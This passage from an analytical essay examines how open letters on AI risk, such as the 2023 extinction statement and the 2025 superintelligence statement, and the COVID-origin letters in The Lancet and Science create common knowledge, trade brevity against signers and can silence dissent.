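These trials told ordinary people what share of a group held a view. A man in Riyadh who learned that 87 percent of his group agreed with him could conclude that he was in the majority. The May 2023 list gave names but no share, so a researcher who saw its 350 names could conclude only that she was not alone and that some of the people who agreed with her were famous. That was still a useful correction if she had believed that only cranks feared extinction.

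The effect also depends on whose opinions people learn. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which messages about what a group thinks worked better on people who identified strongly with it, and identifying with the group could matter more than living near its members. The Saudi men saw the views of neighbours they would meet again. For a lecturer in Leeds, the equivalent would be a signature from someone in her own department or someone who reviews papers in her field, and the statement may have neither.

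A junior researcher who cites a famous signatory such as Hinton can seem to be reporting a serious opinion instead of confessing an odd one, an advantage that citing a percentage lacks. Esenaliev and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Bursztyn and others, which found that people expect less stigma for dissent, and express it more, when they have a respectable excuse. This finding probably applies to expert statements better than the findings on job applications do.

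The findings on speaking apply better to the Center for AI Safety's statement than those on spending. Climate trials that barely changed how people spent their money or lived found small signs that people became more willing to talk, which was the aim given in the statement's preamble. But people who had overestimated support for a carbon tax gave less when they learned the truth, and a researcher who thought nearly everyone shared her fear could similarly find a list of 350 names discouraging. The Kyrgyz trial suggests that publicity would make this worse.

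Organisers could test an open letter directly by showing it to a random half of a group of AI researchers before publication, and later comparing how often the two halves raised the subject under their own names. They would need about 430 people in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on sign-ups in Riyadh, and about 6,300 in each half for one as small as that across the 11 countries in the climate research. They would have to finish the trial before newspapers covered the letter. After that, nearly everyone in the other half would have heard of it, and researchers could only compare what people said before and after, without a control group.

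## Why this aim favours few words

A very short text works better when organisers mainly want worried people to learn that others share their worry, though it tells readers less about what each signer thinks. A text meant to change a policy needs some length, because a minister has to learn what to do and why. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 is about 590 words long, while the sentence that the Center for AI Safety published two months later has 22 words.

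### Each added claim can lose signers

Suppose 1,000 people are worried about AI, and 70 percent of them accept any given claim, whatever they think of the other claims. If people sign only statements they accept in full, a statement with one claim can get 700 signatures, one with three claims can get 343 (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and one with six can get about 118.

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the March letter, put their names to far more than six claims. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also called on the laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. It listed seven further measures, including new regulators, watermarks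 on synthetic material and liability for harm caused by AI.

Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers of the May statement had not wanted to push for "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". If each intervention independently had 70 percent support, none of the 1,000 would be likely to support all 30.

That calculation overstates the loss when opinions go together, as they usually do. Suppose half of the 1,000 trust the organisers and accept 95 percent of their claims, while the other half accept 45 percent. The average is still 70 percent, so one claim keeps 700 people, but three now keep 474 and six keep 372. If exactly the same 700 people accepted every claim, adding claims would lose nobody. But opinions can also conflict. If the people who want new regulators tend to reject a pause, a text that asks for both will keep fewer people than the calculation predicts. With four claims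 at 70 percent each, it is possible that nobody accepts all four.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. In it, 72 percent thought the field should give safety research a higher priority, and just over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Roughly a fifth to a half of the researchers would agree with a text that combined the two opinions, depending on how far the groups overlap. The share is probably near the top of that range, since someone who fears extinction is likely to want more safety research.

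The calculation also assumes that nobody signs a text they partly reject, which is false. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) e-mailed 143 early signers of the March letter and got answers from 37. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg who had signed, told them, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this." Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University signed although he thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

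If people sign whenever they accept at least four claims out of six, a letter with six claims attracts 744 signers, slightly more than the 700 who would sign a letter with one. A long letter can therefore gather many signatures, but a reader cannot tell which claims each signer rejects, and on these numbers about 21 percent of signers reject any particular claim. If the letter makes only one claim, everyone who signs in good faith accepts it.

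### A milder sentence is safer to sign

A person can agree with a statement and still be afraid to sign it. The researcher in the earlier example faced an initial penalty of 10 for speaking and valued honesty at 3, so she needed seven colleagues to speak first. Suppose that 10 is the penalty for saying that AI could kill everyone, and that the penalty for saying that the risk deserves attention starts at 6. Her threshold for the milder statement is then three. An organiser can lower her threshold by softening the statement, whereas making her department more tolerant would take longer.

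The milder sentence also says less of what she thinks, so signing it may be worth only 2 to her. Her threshold is then four, which is still well below seven. Softening the words helps as long as it reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the satisfaction of having spoken. But if she softened them so far that she said only that AI has risks as well as benefits, she wouldn't need to wait for anyone, and her colleagues would learn nothing.

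Milder wording lowers many people's thresholds at once, which would have brought in all ten of the colleagues who stopped at one speaker.

A researcher who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, and who signs a sentence calling the risk a priority, brings her public view closer to her private one, but the two still differ. If fear of her colleagues kept her from going further, she is still falsifying her preference in Kuran's sense. She may find it easier to say more now that they know she worries. But the other signatories endorsed only the mild sentence, so their names count for little towards her threshold for stating her stronger view.

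### Newspapers can print the whole text

In David Lewis's account of common knowledge, a public event has to point everyone to the same conclusion. Roose printed the entire May sentence in the second paragraph of his article, but he described the March letter in one sentence and quoted a dozen words from it about an "out-of-control race".

A different reporter might have chosen different words. If two newspapers each pick two of a letter's six claims at random, their readers will learn the same pair only one time in 15 and will have no claim in common 40 percent of the time. In practice reporters tend to pick the most dramatic part, so readers of the March letter's coverage did learn the same thing, that some experts wanted a pause. Within days, the Future of Life Institute had to explain in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all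 AI research.

People also remembered the demand for a pause longer than the rest of the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, declined to sign the March 2023 letter but was happy to sign the May statement. Mowshowitz complains in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that opponents have for years used the March letter against anyone who warns about advanced AI, by claiming that such people must want a pause. If that is right, the letter did create common knowledge, but of its most divisive demand. A worried researcher who opposed a pause may have found it harder to speak afterwards, because her colleagues would assume she supported one.

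### What a signature reveals

Organisers pay for mild wording in what readers can infer from a name. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 worried people are strongly worried and 500 mildly so, and that they sign at these rates:

| | Mild sentence | Hard demand |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly worried people who sign | 350 (70%) | 150 (30%) |
| Mildly worried people who sign | 250 (50%) | 10 (2%) |
| All signers | 600 | 160 |
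| Share of signers who are strongly worried | 58% | 94% |

Before seeing any list, a reader would give even odds that a worried person was strongly worried. Learning that the person signed the mild sentence would hardly change that estimate, but learning that they signed the hard demand would make the reader almost certain. If only 100 of the 1,000 were strongly worried, they would make up 13 percent of those who signed the mild sentence and about 63 percent of those who signed the hard demand.

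The mild list still contains more strongly worried people, 350 against 150, but readers can't pick them out. It may also be good at separating worried people from unworried ones. If another 1,000 people have no worries at all, and 2 percent of them sign the mild sentence out of carelessness or politeness, 97 percent of the signers are worried. That would have been enough to correct the belief Hendrycks complained of, that only a handful of people feared catastrophe. If 20 percent of the unworried signed, perhaps because they thought it good publicity, as some suspect executives did with the May statement, the share would fall to 75 percent.

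The rates in the table are invented, and the answers that Struckman and Kupiec received suggest that 2 percent is too low for the hard demand. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. Some wanted to alert regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. If 15 percent of mildly worried people signed the hard demand for reasons like these, the strongly worried share of signers would drop from 94 percent to 67 percent.

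The evidence is weak because only a quarter of those e-mailed replied, and they did so after weeks of public argument about the letter, when some may have wanted to distance themselves from it. Even so, a strong demand might be easy to sign. A professor who expects nobody to obey a call for a pause loses nothing by supporting it. For Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the same call meant stopping his company's main work for half a year. Whether people signed the March letter therefore depended partly on how much they stood to lose, and a reader could not safely conclude that those who refused were less worried than those who signed.

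### A short text with a demand in it

A statement can share the Center's aim of creating common knowledge and still make a demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Institute also borrowed the Center's phrase, writing that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many prominent people were against a rush to build such systems.

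The Institute left out the Center's remark about the difficulty of voicing concerns. Its list was also meant to show how many people opposed a course of action, whereas the May 2023 list was meant to show how many took a risk seriously. The Institute's preamble does not quite match its demand, since a person can oppose a rush without wanting a prohibition.

The list of signers changed with the demand. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed in May 2023. The other signers include Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, the actor Stephen Fry and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The statement had 32,214 signers when Mowshowitz wrote about it and later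 passed 134,000.

The heads of the AI companies did not sign the Superintelligence Statement. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* points out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have said publicly that they would slow down if they could, or that they wish they had more time. Hassabis and Amodei had signed the May 2023 sentence. Their absence this time fits the idea that a demand puts off some signers, but more than two years had passed, and they may also have become less worried or more committed to the race.

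Whether the exchange was good depends on whose silence the organisers hope to break. A senator might feel safer beside Bannon and Rice, but a computer science lecturer who fears her colleagues' ridicule would probably get more help from one respected name in her own field.

The Institute also released a national poll, in which 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Unlike a list of names, the poll showed what share of people held each view, but it measured the general public, so a researcher could not learn from it how many of her colleagues agreed with her.

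The thirty-word statement was short enough for every newspaper to print, but readers disagreed about what it meant. Russell, who signed it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz thought that any reasonable version would have little effect on AI development for the next few years. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposed the statement, could not see how existing research could continue. Sriram Krishnan, then an adviser at the White House, called it a "Stop AI" letter.

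### A longer text with a milder demand

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 157 words. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement is seven times as long as the sentence of May 2023 and five times as long as the call for a prohibition, yet some of its signatories had not signed that call.

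In a second article, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz admires how the drafters asked for the ability to slow down without asking anyone to slow down now, and chose the verb "pace" over "pause" or "stop". They also avoided spelling out the danger of extinction. He thinks the text comes close to the best possible balance between how much a letter says and how many important people sign it, and that the word "stop" would have lost many of them.

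Some found even this version risky to sign. On the day it came out, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are weak evidence of how widely researchers at the companies shared the view, because the staff numbers include many people who do no research.

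Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for two decades, welcomed the statement but accused its drafters of "softpedaling". The statement refers to needing time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that ordinary readers would think of security breaches at AI companies, while many signers meant the possibility that machines could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible but thought this was the right choice.

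The statement's vagueness probably helped it collect names, but it is a serious weakness for creating common knowledge. A worried engineer who reads the statement cannot tell whether the signers share her fear of extinction or want better computer security. A short sentence containing the word "extinction" would have made this clear. Brevity also attracts signers, and unlike vagueness, it helps readers reach the same conclusion.

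### Signers who disagree about almost everything

The Center for AI Safety organised another statement in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The signers conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people should reject what they see as a reckless attempt to gain power.

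Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the signers include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. The heads of two organisations that campaign for a pause also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which supports freely available AI models. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything", Hendrycks said. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

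The statement makes at least six claims in 69 words, so the simplest version of the wording model predicts a short list of signatories. But all the claims concern one company, and a person who distrusts it will tend to accept them together, much as the trusting half of the 1,000 people accepted 95 percent of what the organisers wrote.

Careful wording can let opponents sign the same statement. Constantin reports that the Center accused Anthropic in its own announcement of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The accusation in the joint statement is that the company lobbied for "self-serving regulation". A campaigner for strict laws can sign that because she thinks Anthropic wanted weak ones, and an accelerationist can sign it because he thinks the company wanted rules that would burden its rivals.

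The organisers did not mention any difficulty in speaking out, and criticising an AI company was hardly taboo by then. Readers learned that distrust of Anthropic extends across camps that usually oppose each other, but not what the signers would want in its place. Campaigners for a pause and accelerationists disagree sharply about that.

| | Words | What the signers ask for | Who signed | What the organisers wanted |
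|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About 590 | A six-month pause and many other measures | More than 31,000 people, few of them from leading AI laboratories | Action by laboratories and governments |
| May 2023 | 22 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Leading scientists and the heads of three AI companies | To make concerns easier to voice and show how many share them |
| October 2025 | 30 | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence | More than 134,000 people, including politicians of left and right | To show how many oppose a rush |
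| July 2026 | 157 | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Help from the US government |
| November 2026 | 69 | Rejection of one company's attempt to gain power | More than 1,000 people from opposed camps | To challenge that company's reputation for safety |

The numbers of signers are not comparable, because the Future of Life Institute invited the public to sign its two texts, while *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of AI companies. The kinds of people who signed are more informative. Company leaders signed in May 2023 and July 2026, when the texts required nothing of them immediately, and mostly did not sign texts that required immediate action. The length of the text seems to have mattered much less to them.

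### Whether agreement on so little is empty

Ball's main objection to the October 2025 statement was that it is pleasant to sign but would be unpleasant to carry out. He argued that any real version of the prohibition would need worldwide enforcement, and he feared a global body with nearly unchecked power. People who agree on the statement's wording without considering what it would require may not agree on anything important.

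Scott Alexander replied that people can first state what they care about, so that everyone knows it, and work out specific plans afterwards. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered, correctly, that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. But this is an objection to prohibition as a policy, and it does not address the claim that people may find it useful to learn how many others want a ban.

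Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence, because his concern was the condition about proving safety first. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed that the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have stayed silent. If Ball was right about himself, even words meant to soften a text can lose it support.

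Nine months later Ball, by then working at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing it. Few words were a drawback for him, because the 30-word statement he had objected to named a goal without a method. *Pacing the Frontier* used 157 words to ask for a method and did not commit anyone to the goal.

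The May 2023 sentence is less empty than it looks. Everybody would sign an empty sentence, but well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng disagreed with this one. Still, "a global priority" can mean more money for research, licences for laboratories or an outright ban, and the signers had not chosen among them.

The Center for AI Safety treated choosing policies as a separate task from the statement. A week after the statement, it reported that it had written in support of several proposals from AI ethics researchers, including legal liability for developers and a human power to override automated decisions. It argued that such measures would help against many kinds of harm. The signatories had not endorsed these proposals by signing the sentence, so the Center could argue for them only in its own name.

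This division of labour is sound if organisers and readers respect it. A list meant to show worried researchers that others share their worry does not need a policy, and adding one would put off some signers. The arrangement fails when somebody counts the signatures as support for a measure that the signers never saw. The law professor Laurence Tribe, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the AI researcher Igor Babuschkin all signed the May 2023 sentence, as did Amodei. By November 2026 they were accusing his company of recklessness.

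## How a list of names can mislead or silence

A published list makes it safer to agree with the people on it, but it can also make disagreeing riskier, so that the doubters become the ones who hide their views.

### Fear and doubt at Love Canal

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) applies the theory of hidden opinions to public scares. It starts from the **availability heuristic**, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In an **availability cascade**, talk about a danger brings it to mind more easily, so more people come to believe in it and talk about it. Informational and reputational cascades both drive the process and feed each other.

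Kuran and Sunstein's main example of an availability cascade is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls. The Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953, covered the waste and sold the land to the local school board for $1. More than 200 houses went up there. The canal overflowed in 1976, and stories spread about burnt children and black sludge. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, organised her neighbours and worked to keep the story in the news. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start such cascades **availability entrepreneurs**, whether their motives are selfish or generous.

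In early 1979 Congress heard about studies reporting very high rates of miscarriage and nervous breakdown in the area. Other scientists discredited the studies two years later. Until then, anyone who urged caution risked fierce criticism and accusations of helping with a cover-up. The governor's panel of experts endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its findings had no noticeable effect. In 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and Congress passed a law to clean up waste sites. Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the work by 1994.

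Kuran and Sunstein say only that nobody had proved a significant danger at Love Canal, not that the waste was harmless. Their explanation of why doubters keep quiet does not depend on whether it was. Once nearly everyone calls a place deadly, people who agree need not give reasons, while anyone who disagrees has to justify herself at length and may say nothing just to be left alone. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may also exaggerate the danger in case the public later decides it was serious.

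A calculation like the one for the worried AI researcher shows how a list could silence someone. Suppose a virologist thinks an unpopular theory deserves study. Saying so is worth 3 to her and the penalty for it is 2, so she speaks. Now suppose the penalty rises by 0.1 for each respected colleague who publicly condemns the theory. Eleven signers on a letter would be enough to push the penalty above 3. A letter with 27 raises it to 4.7, so she stays silent, though she has learned nothing new about the theory. Colleagues who notice that nobody objects to the letter may then conclude that everybody agrees with it.

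Kuran and Sunstein did not think such campaigns were always harmful. They wrote that campaigns often start debate about problems people had lived with for years but rarely mentioned. The Center for AI Safety described the purpose of its one-sentence statement in almost the same way.

### Two letters about the origin of COVID-19

In February 2020, 27 public health scientists published a letter of just over 300 words in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They praised their Chinese colleagues and wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin".

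Read literally, the letter leaves room for a laboratory accident, since a scientist could catch a naturally evolved virus from a bat sample. But many readers took it more broadly. China Daily's *Global health experts condemn virus conspiracy against Chinese scientists* used the letter to rebut a rumour about a Chinese biological weapon, and Times Higher Education's *Elite journals under scrutiny over role in Wuhan lab leak debate* (2021) described critics who thought *The Lancet* had helped to dismiss the idea of a leak. The phrase "conspiracy theories" grouped a laboratory accident with a secret weapon, although an accident is much easier to believe.

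The signers declared that they had no competing interests. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had funded and worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the leak theory. Two of the other signers sat on EcoHealth Alliance's board, one was its executive vice president and one advised it on science and policy. *Newly surfaced Daszak email*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, quotes messages obtained through public records requests in which Daszak wrote that the statement should not "be identifiable as coming from any one organization or person". When another signer, Linda Saif, suggested adding evidence that nobody had made the virus in a laboratory, Daszak preferred to "stick to a broad statement".

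U.S. Right to Know overstates when it says the letter had no references against a laboratory origin, because the signers cited published studies of the virus's genome. But readers could not know that Daszak, who organised the letter, had a stake in the answer. In June 2021 *The Lancet* invited all 27 signers to reconsider their declarations of competing interests. According to Times Higher Education, the journal then published a long disclosure for Daszak that still did not name the Wuhan Institute.

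The following month, 24 of the 27 signed a second letter, *Science, not speculation, is essential to determine how SARS-CoV-2 reached humans* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2021). In it they described the first letter as expressing a "working view" that the virus most likely came from nature, and added that opinions "are neither data nor conclusions". That position is reasonable, but much milder than condemning the alternative as a conspiracy theory.

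The other letter appeared in *Science* in May 2021, with 18 signers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, organised it with Jesse Bloom and Alina Chan. According to *Understanding the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021), published by Fred Hutch, the research centre where Bloom works, the signers asked people to "take hypotheses about both natural and laboratory spillovers seriously". They wanted a new investigation and took no side.

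Signers could therefore disagree about the answer. Zimmer and Gorman (2021) reported in the *New York Times* that one of them, the epidemiologist Sarah Cobey, thought an animal origin was more likely than not. Another, Ralph Baric, had collaborated with Shi Zhengli, a Chinese virologist who studies coronaviruses. His ties might have given him a reason to avoid the subject, so his signature was more informative.

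### Did the first letter create a silence, and did the second end it?

Many of the scientists who signed the *Science* letter in May 2021 had not spoken on the subject before. In Stanford Magazine's *Germ Theories* (2021), Relman recalled publishing an article in November 2020 that made the same point as the letter but attracted far less attention. He doubted that he would have spoken out at 40 or 45, when he was just getting started. In *An appeal for an objective, open, and transparent scientific debate* (2021), van Helden, Butler and 14 other scientists blamed the 2020 statement for silencing discussion.

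The *Lancet* letter was only one of several pressures. In March 2020 five scientists wrote in a widely cited paper that no laboratory scenario was plausible. *Breaking Trust*, a 2026 review of how American health officials communicated during the pandemic, describes a private meeting in February 2020 at which Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, heard that the virus might have come from a laboratory. Several people there spoke of the need to quell the theory and later wrote the paper. They may have changed their minds as they studied the evidence, so this does not prove that they misrepresented their views. But the public did not learn that experts had taken the possibility seriously.

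Donald Trump and other Republicans also promoted the laboratory theory, and scientists who disliked Trump may not have wanted to be associated with it. Two well-known scientists had no objection to the text of the *Science* letter but hesitated to sign it because they thought that readers would see it as an endorsement of the theory and that it would feed racism against Asians. An outsider would see the same silence whether a scientist feared harming others or damaging their own reputation.

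Attitudes to the lab-leak theory changed quickly after the *Science* letter. Times Higher Education noted in June that much of the press had mocked the idea only a month earlier. According to The Times of Israel's *Facebook reverses ban on posts claiming COVID-19 was lab-made*, Facebook had banned such claims in February. It lifted the ban in May, within two weeks of the letter. Miller and Madhani (2021), in *Biden orders probe into origins of coronavirus*, reported that the administration had spent months minimising the theory. On 26 May President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to investigate both explanations further. When Relman testified to a House subcommittee in July, he got about 95 percent of the questions, and Democrats seemed as interested as Republicans.

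It is tempting to credit the letter with all of this, but Biden revealed in his *Statement by President Joe Biden on the Investigation* (2021) that he had commissioned a first report from the agencies in March, two months before the letter came out. Other things had changed too:

- Trump had left office in January.
- A World Health Organization team had called a leak extremely unlikely in March, and the US government and others complained that China had not cooperated fully with it.
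- KTVZ's *Biden tasks intelligence community to report on Covid origins in 90 days* mentions an intelligence report that several researchers at the Wuhan Institute had gone to hospital in November 2019.

The letter probably did more for scientists than for the president. Relman received many emails thanking him, though he is not a neutral judge of his own letter. It may have helped mainly by giving virologists 18 respected colleagues to cite, none of whom had to believe in a leak to sign.

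The penalties then shifted towards the other side. An acquaintance phoned Relman to say that a scientist who had called the laboratory theory a conspiracy theory was getting death threats. Miller and Madhani found that officials still strongly doubted the laboratory theory in private, even as the president ordered an inquiry into it. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) now presents a leak as the true origin of the virus, so a government scientist who favours an animal origin may have some reason to be careful. According to Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the release of Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument again in July 2026.

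### What an anonymous poll added

For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues invited 1,138 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists to answer an anonymous survey on the pandemic's origin, and 168 in 47 countries did. On average, they put the probability of a natural origin at 77 percent and of a research accident at 21 percent. Four in five thought a natural origin more likely than not. Only 12 percent said no more research into the question was needed.

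Neither letter fits these figures perfectly. The *Lancet* signers had the more popular answer, but experts who give a theory a one in five chance do not regard it as a conspiracy theory. The *Science* signers were right that most of their colleagues would want more research, but someone who read that both theories "remain viable" might have thought that experts were evenly split. Kristian Andersen, who had co-written the paper dismissing a laboratory origin, objected to this "false equivalence" when the letter came out.

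The poll took place more than three years after the *Lancet* letter, so it cannot show what experts thought in 2020. Only 15 percent of those invited completed it. Medical Brief reported that some people on social media praised it while others called it a "fake study". John Halstead proposed the poll because people kept making claims about what most experts believed without figures to support them.

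### Company heads on the May 2023 list

By the day after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, the press had offered several cynical explanations for it. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer quoted in the Los Angeles Times, noted that the Center's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected to executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper compared this with Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then got a say when governments wrote the rules. The Atlantic noted that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had spent the previous several weeks touring capitals to ask for limited regulation. Critics told the magazine that the companies' proposed rules looked weak and self-serving. The headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested that the statement might be more hype.

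Kuran and Sunstein observed that people discount a chemical industry spokesman who says that a waste dump is safe. A spokesman who said that his company's waste might be deadly would be more convincing, because the admission would hurt sales. An AI executive's warning would be convincing for the same reason if it put customers off. But the critics think such warnings attract customers by suggesting that the product is powerful enough to end the world.

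Suppose a sincerely worried executive would sign a statement with a probability of 80 percent, and one who only wanted publicity with a probability of 60 percent. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of sincerity only from 50 to 57 percent after seeing the signature. With these numbers, the signatures are almost no evidence that the executives are worried.

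There are three good replies to the charge of marketing. First, most of the signers were not company heads. Hinton had left Google, and many others were professors with no product to sell. Second, some executives had voiced the worry before they had anything to advertise. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Third, the Center printed the executives' positions beside their names, so a reader could discount Altman's signature, whereas the *Lancet* signers had declared no competing interests.

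These replies do not rule out an interest in regulation. A person can fear a technology and also want to write the rules for it. The Center could have helped its case by explaining its funding to the Los Angeles Times, which asked about it and got no immediate answer.

### Did the list make a disputed view look settled?

Headlines in May 2023 reported that hundreds of experts feared extinction, and someone who read nothing else might have supposed that nearly all experts did. The signers had not claimed this. The Center wrote of a growing number of experts, and its sentence did not condemn anyone who disagreed. In 2020, by contrast, the *Lancet* signers wrote that scientists "overwhelmingly conclude" that the virus came from wildlife, and they closed with "We speak in one voice".

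This difference in wording matters more than the number of names. A virologist who doubted the *Lancet* letter had to defend an idea that 27 colleagues had just called a conspiracy theory. The signers of the AI extinction statement had not labelled people who disagreed, so Andrew Ng could write that he did not share their fear without having to answer such a charge. The survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier suggests that the fear was neither fringe nor close to unanimous.

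Still, Ng and Yann LeCun were famous enough to disagree safely. A junior employee whose chief executive had signed might have found it harder, and the two men's dissent is poor evidence that she felt free to disagree. Any exaggeration would also be harder to correct than at Love Canal, where scientists could test the soil. No such test can show whether AI will cause extinction, so an availability cascade about it could last a long time, whether it overstates or understates the risk.

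### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of large language models, argued that the March 2023 letter drew attention to imagined catastrophes and away from harms that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The May statement seemed even more open to the same complaint, because extinction was the only harm it mentioned.

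The toxic waste scare at Love Canal shows that alarm can change which problems people consider important. In a 1987 study by the Environmental Protection Agency, Americans ranked hazardous waste sites as the top environmental problem, ahead of radioactive waste, indoor air pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer. If AI followed the same pattern, talk of extinction would lead people to rank bias and fraud lower.

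Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

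This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one danger reduces a person's worry about another. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, parliaments and funders, which have a fixed number of front pages, hearings and grants. A committee that discusses extinction all morning has no time that morning for discrimination by hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas Kuran and Sunstein describe the effect of months of repetition.

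In partial defence of the Center for AI Safety, it described disinformation as one of eight kinds of risk at the time, and it endorsed several proposals from AI ethics researchers the week after the statement. But few people who read the 22-word sentence will have known about either, and researchers of present harms had reason to feel that the news coverage had overlooked them.

### The people who were asked and did not sign

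Readers of a list never see how many people declined to sign. Suppose an organiser asks people at random to sign a statement. Half of those who agree with it sign, the other half are too busy or too cautious, and nobody who disagrees signs.

| | Field where 70% agree | Field where 10% agree |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Agree with the statement | 700 | 700 |
| Sign it | 350 | 350 |
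| Do not sign it | 650 | 6,650 |

Both lists have 350 names and look the same, but 54 percent of the non-signers in the first field agree with the statement, compared with only about 5 percent in the second. Readers could tell the two fields apart if the organiser reported how many people had been asked.

Organisers start with people they expect to agree, who then suggest friends, so even a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of what the rest of a profession thinks. Relman, unusually, described the answers he got, which were nearly all yes, with two maybes. But he had sought out experts who had not taken a firm position and whose names would carry weight with other scientists.

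A name can also be missing for reasons other than refusal. Emails published by U.S. Right to Know show that Daszak sent Ralph Baric a draft of the *Lancet* letter on 6 February 2020 and later told him that there was no need to sign. Readers could not infer Baric's opinion from his absence, and fifteen months later he signed the letter in *Science*. Others may not sign because they dislike the organiser or the wording, or because they never opened the email.

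It would be enough for organisers to report how many people they approached and how many of them signed, declined or never replied. Publishing the names of people who refused would be a bad solution, because it would pressure them to sign and so create new preference falsification. The Center for AI Safety could have added these numbers below its list, at least for the experts it contacted directly. There are no such numbers for people who found the web form on their own.

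### Polls and statements with two sides

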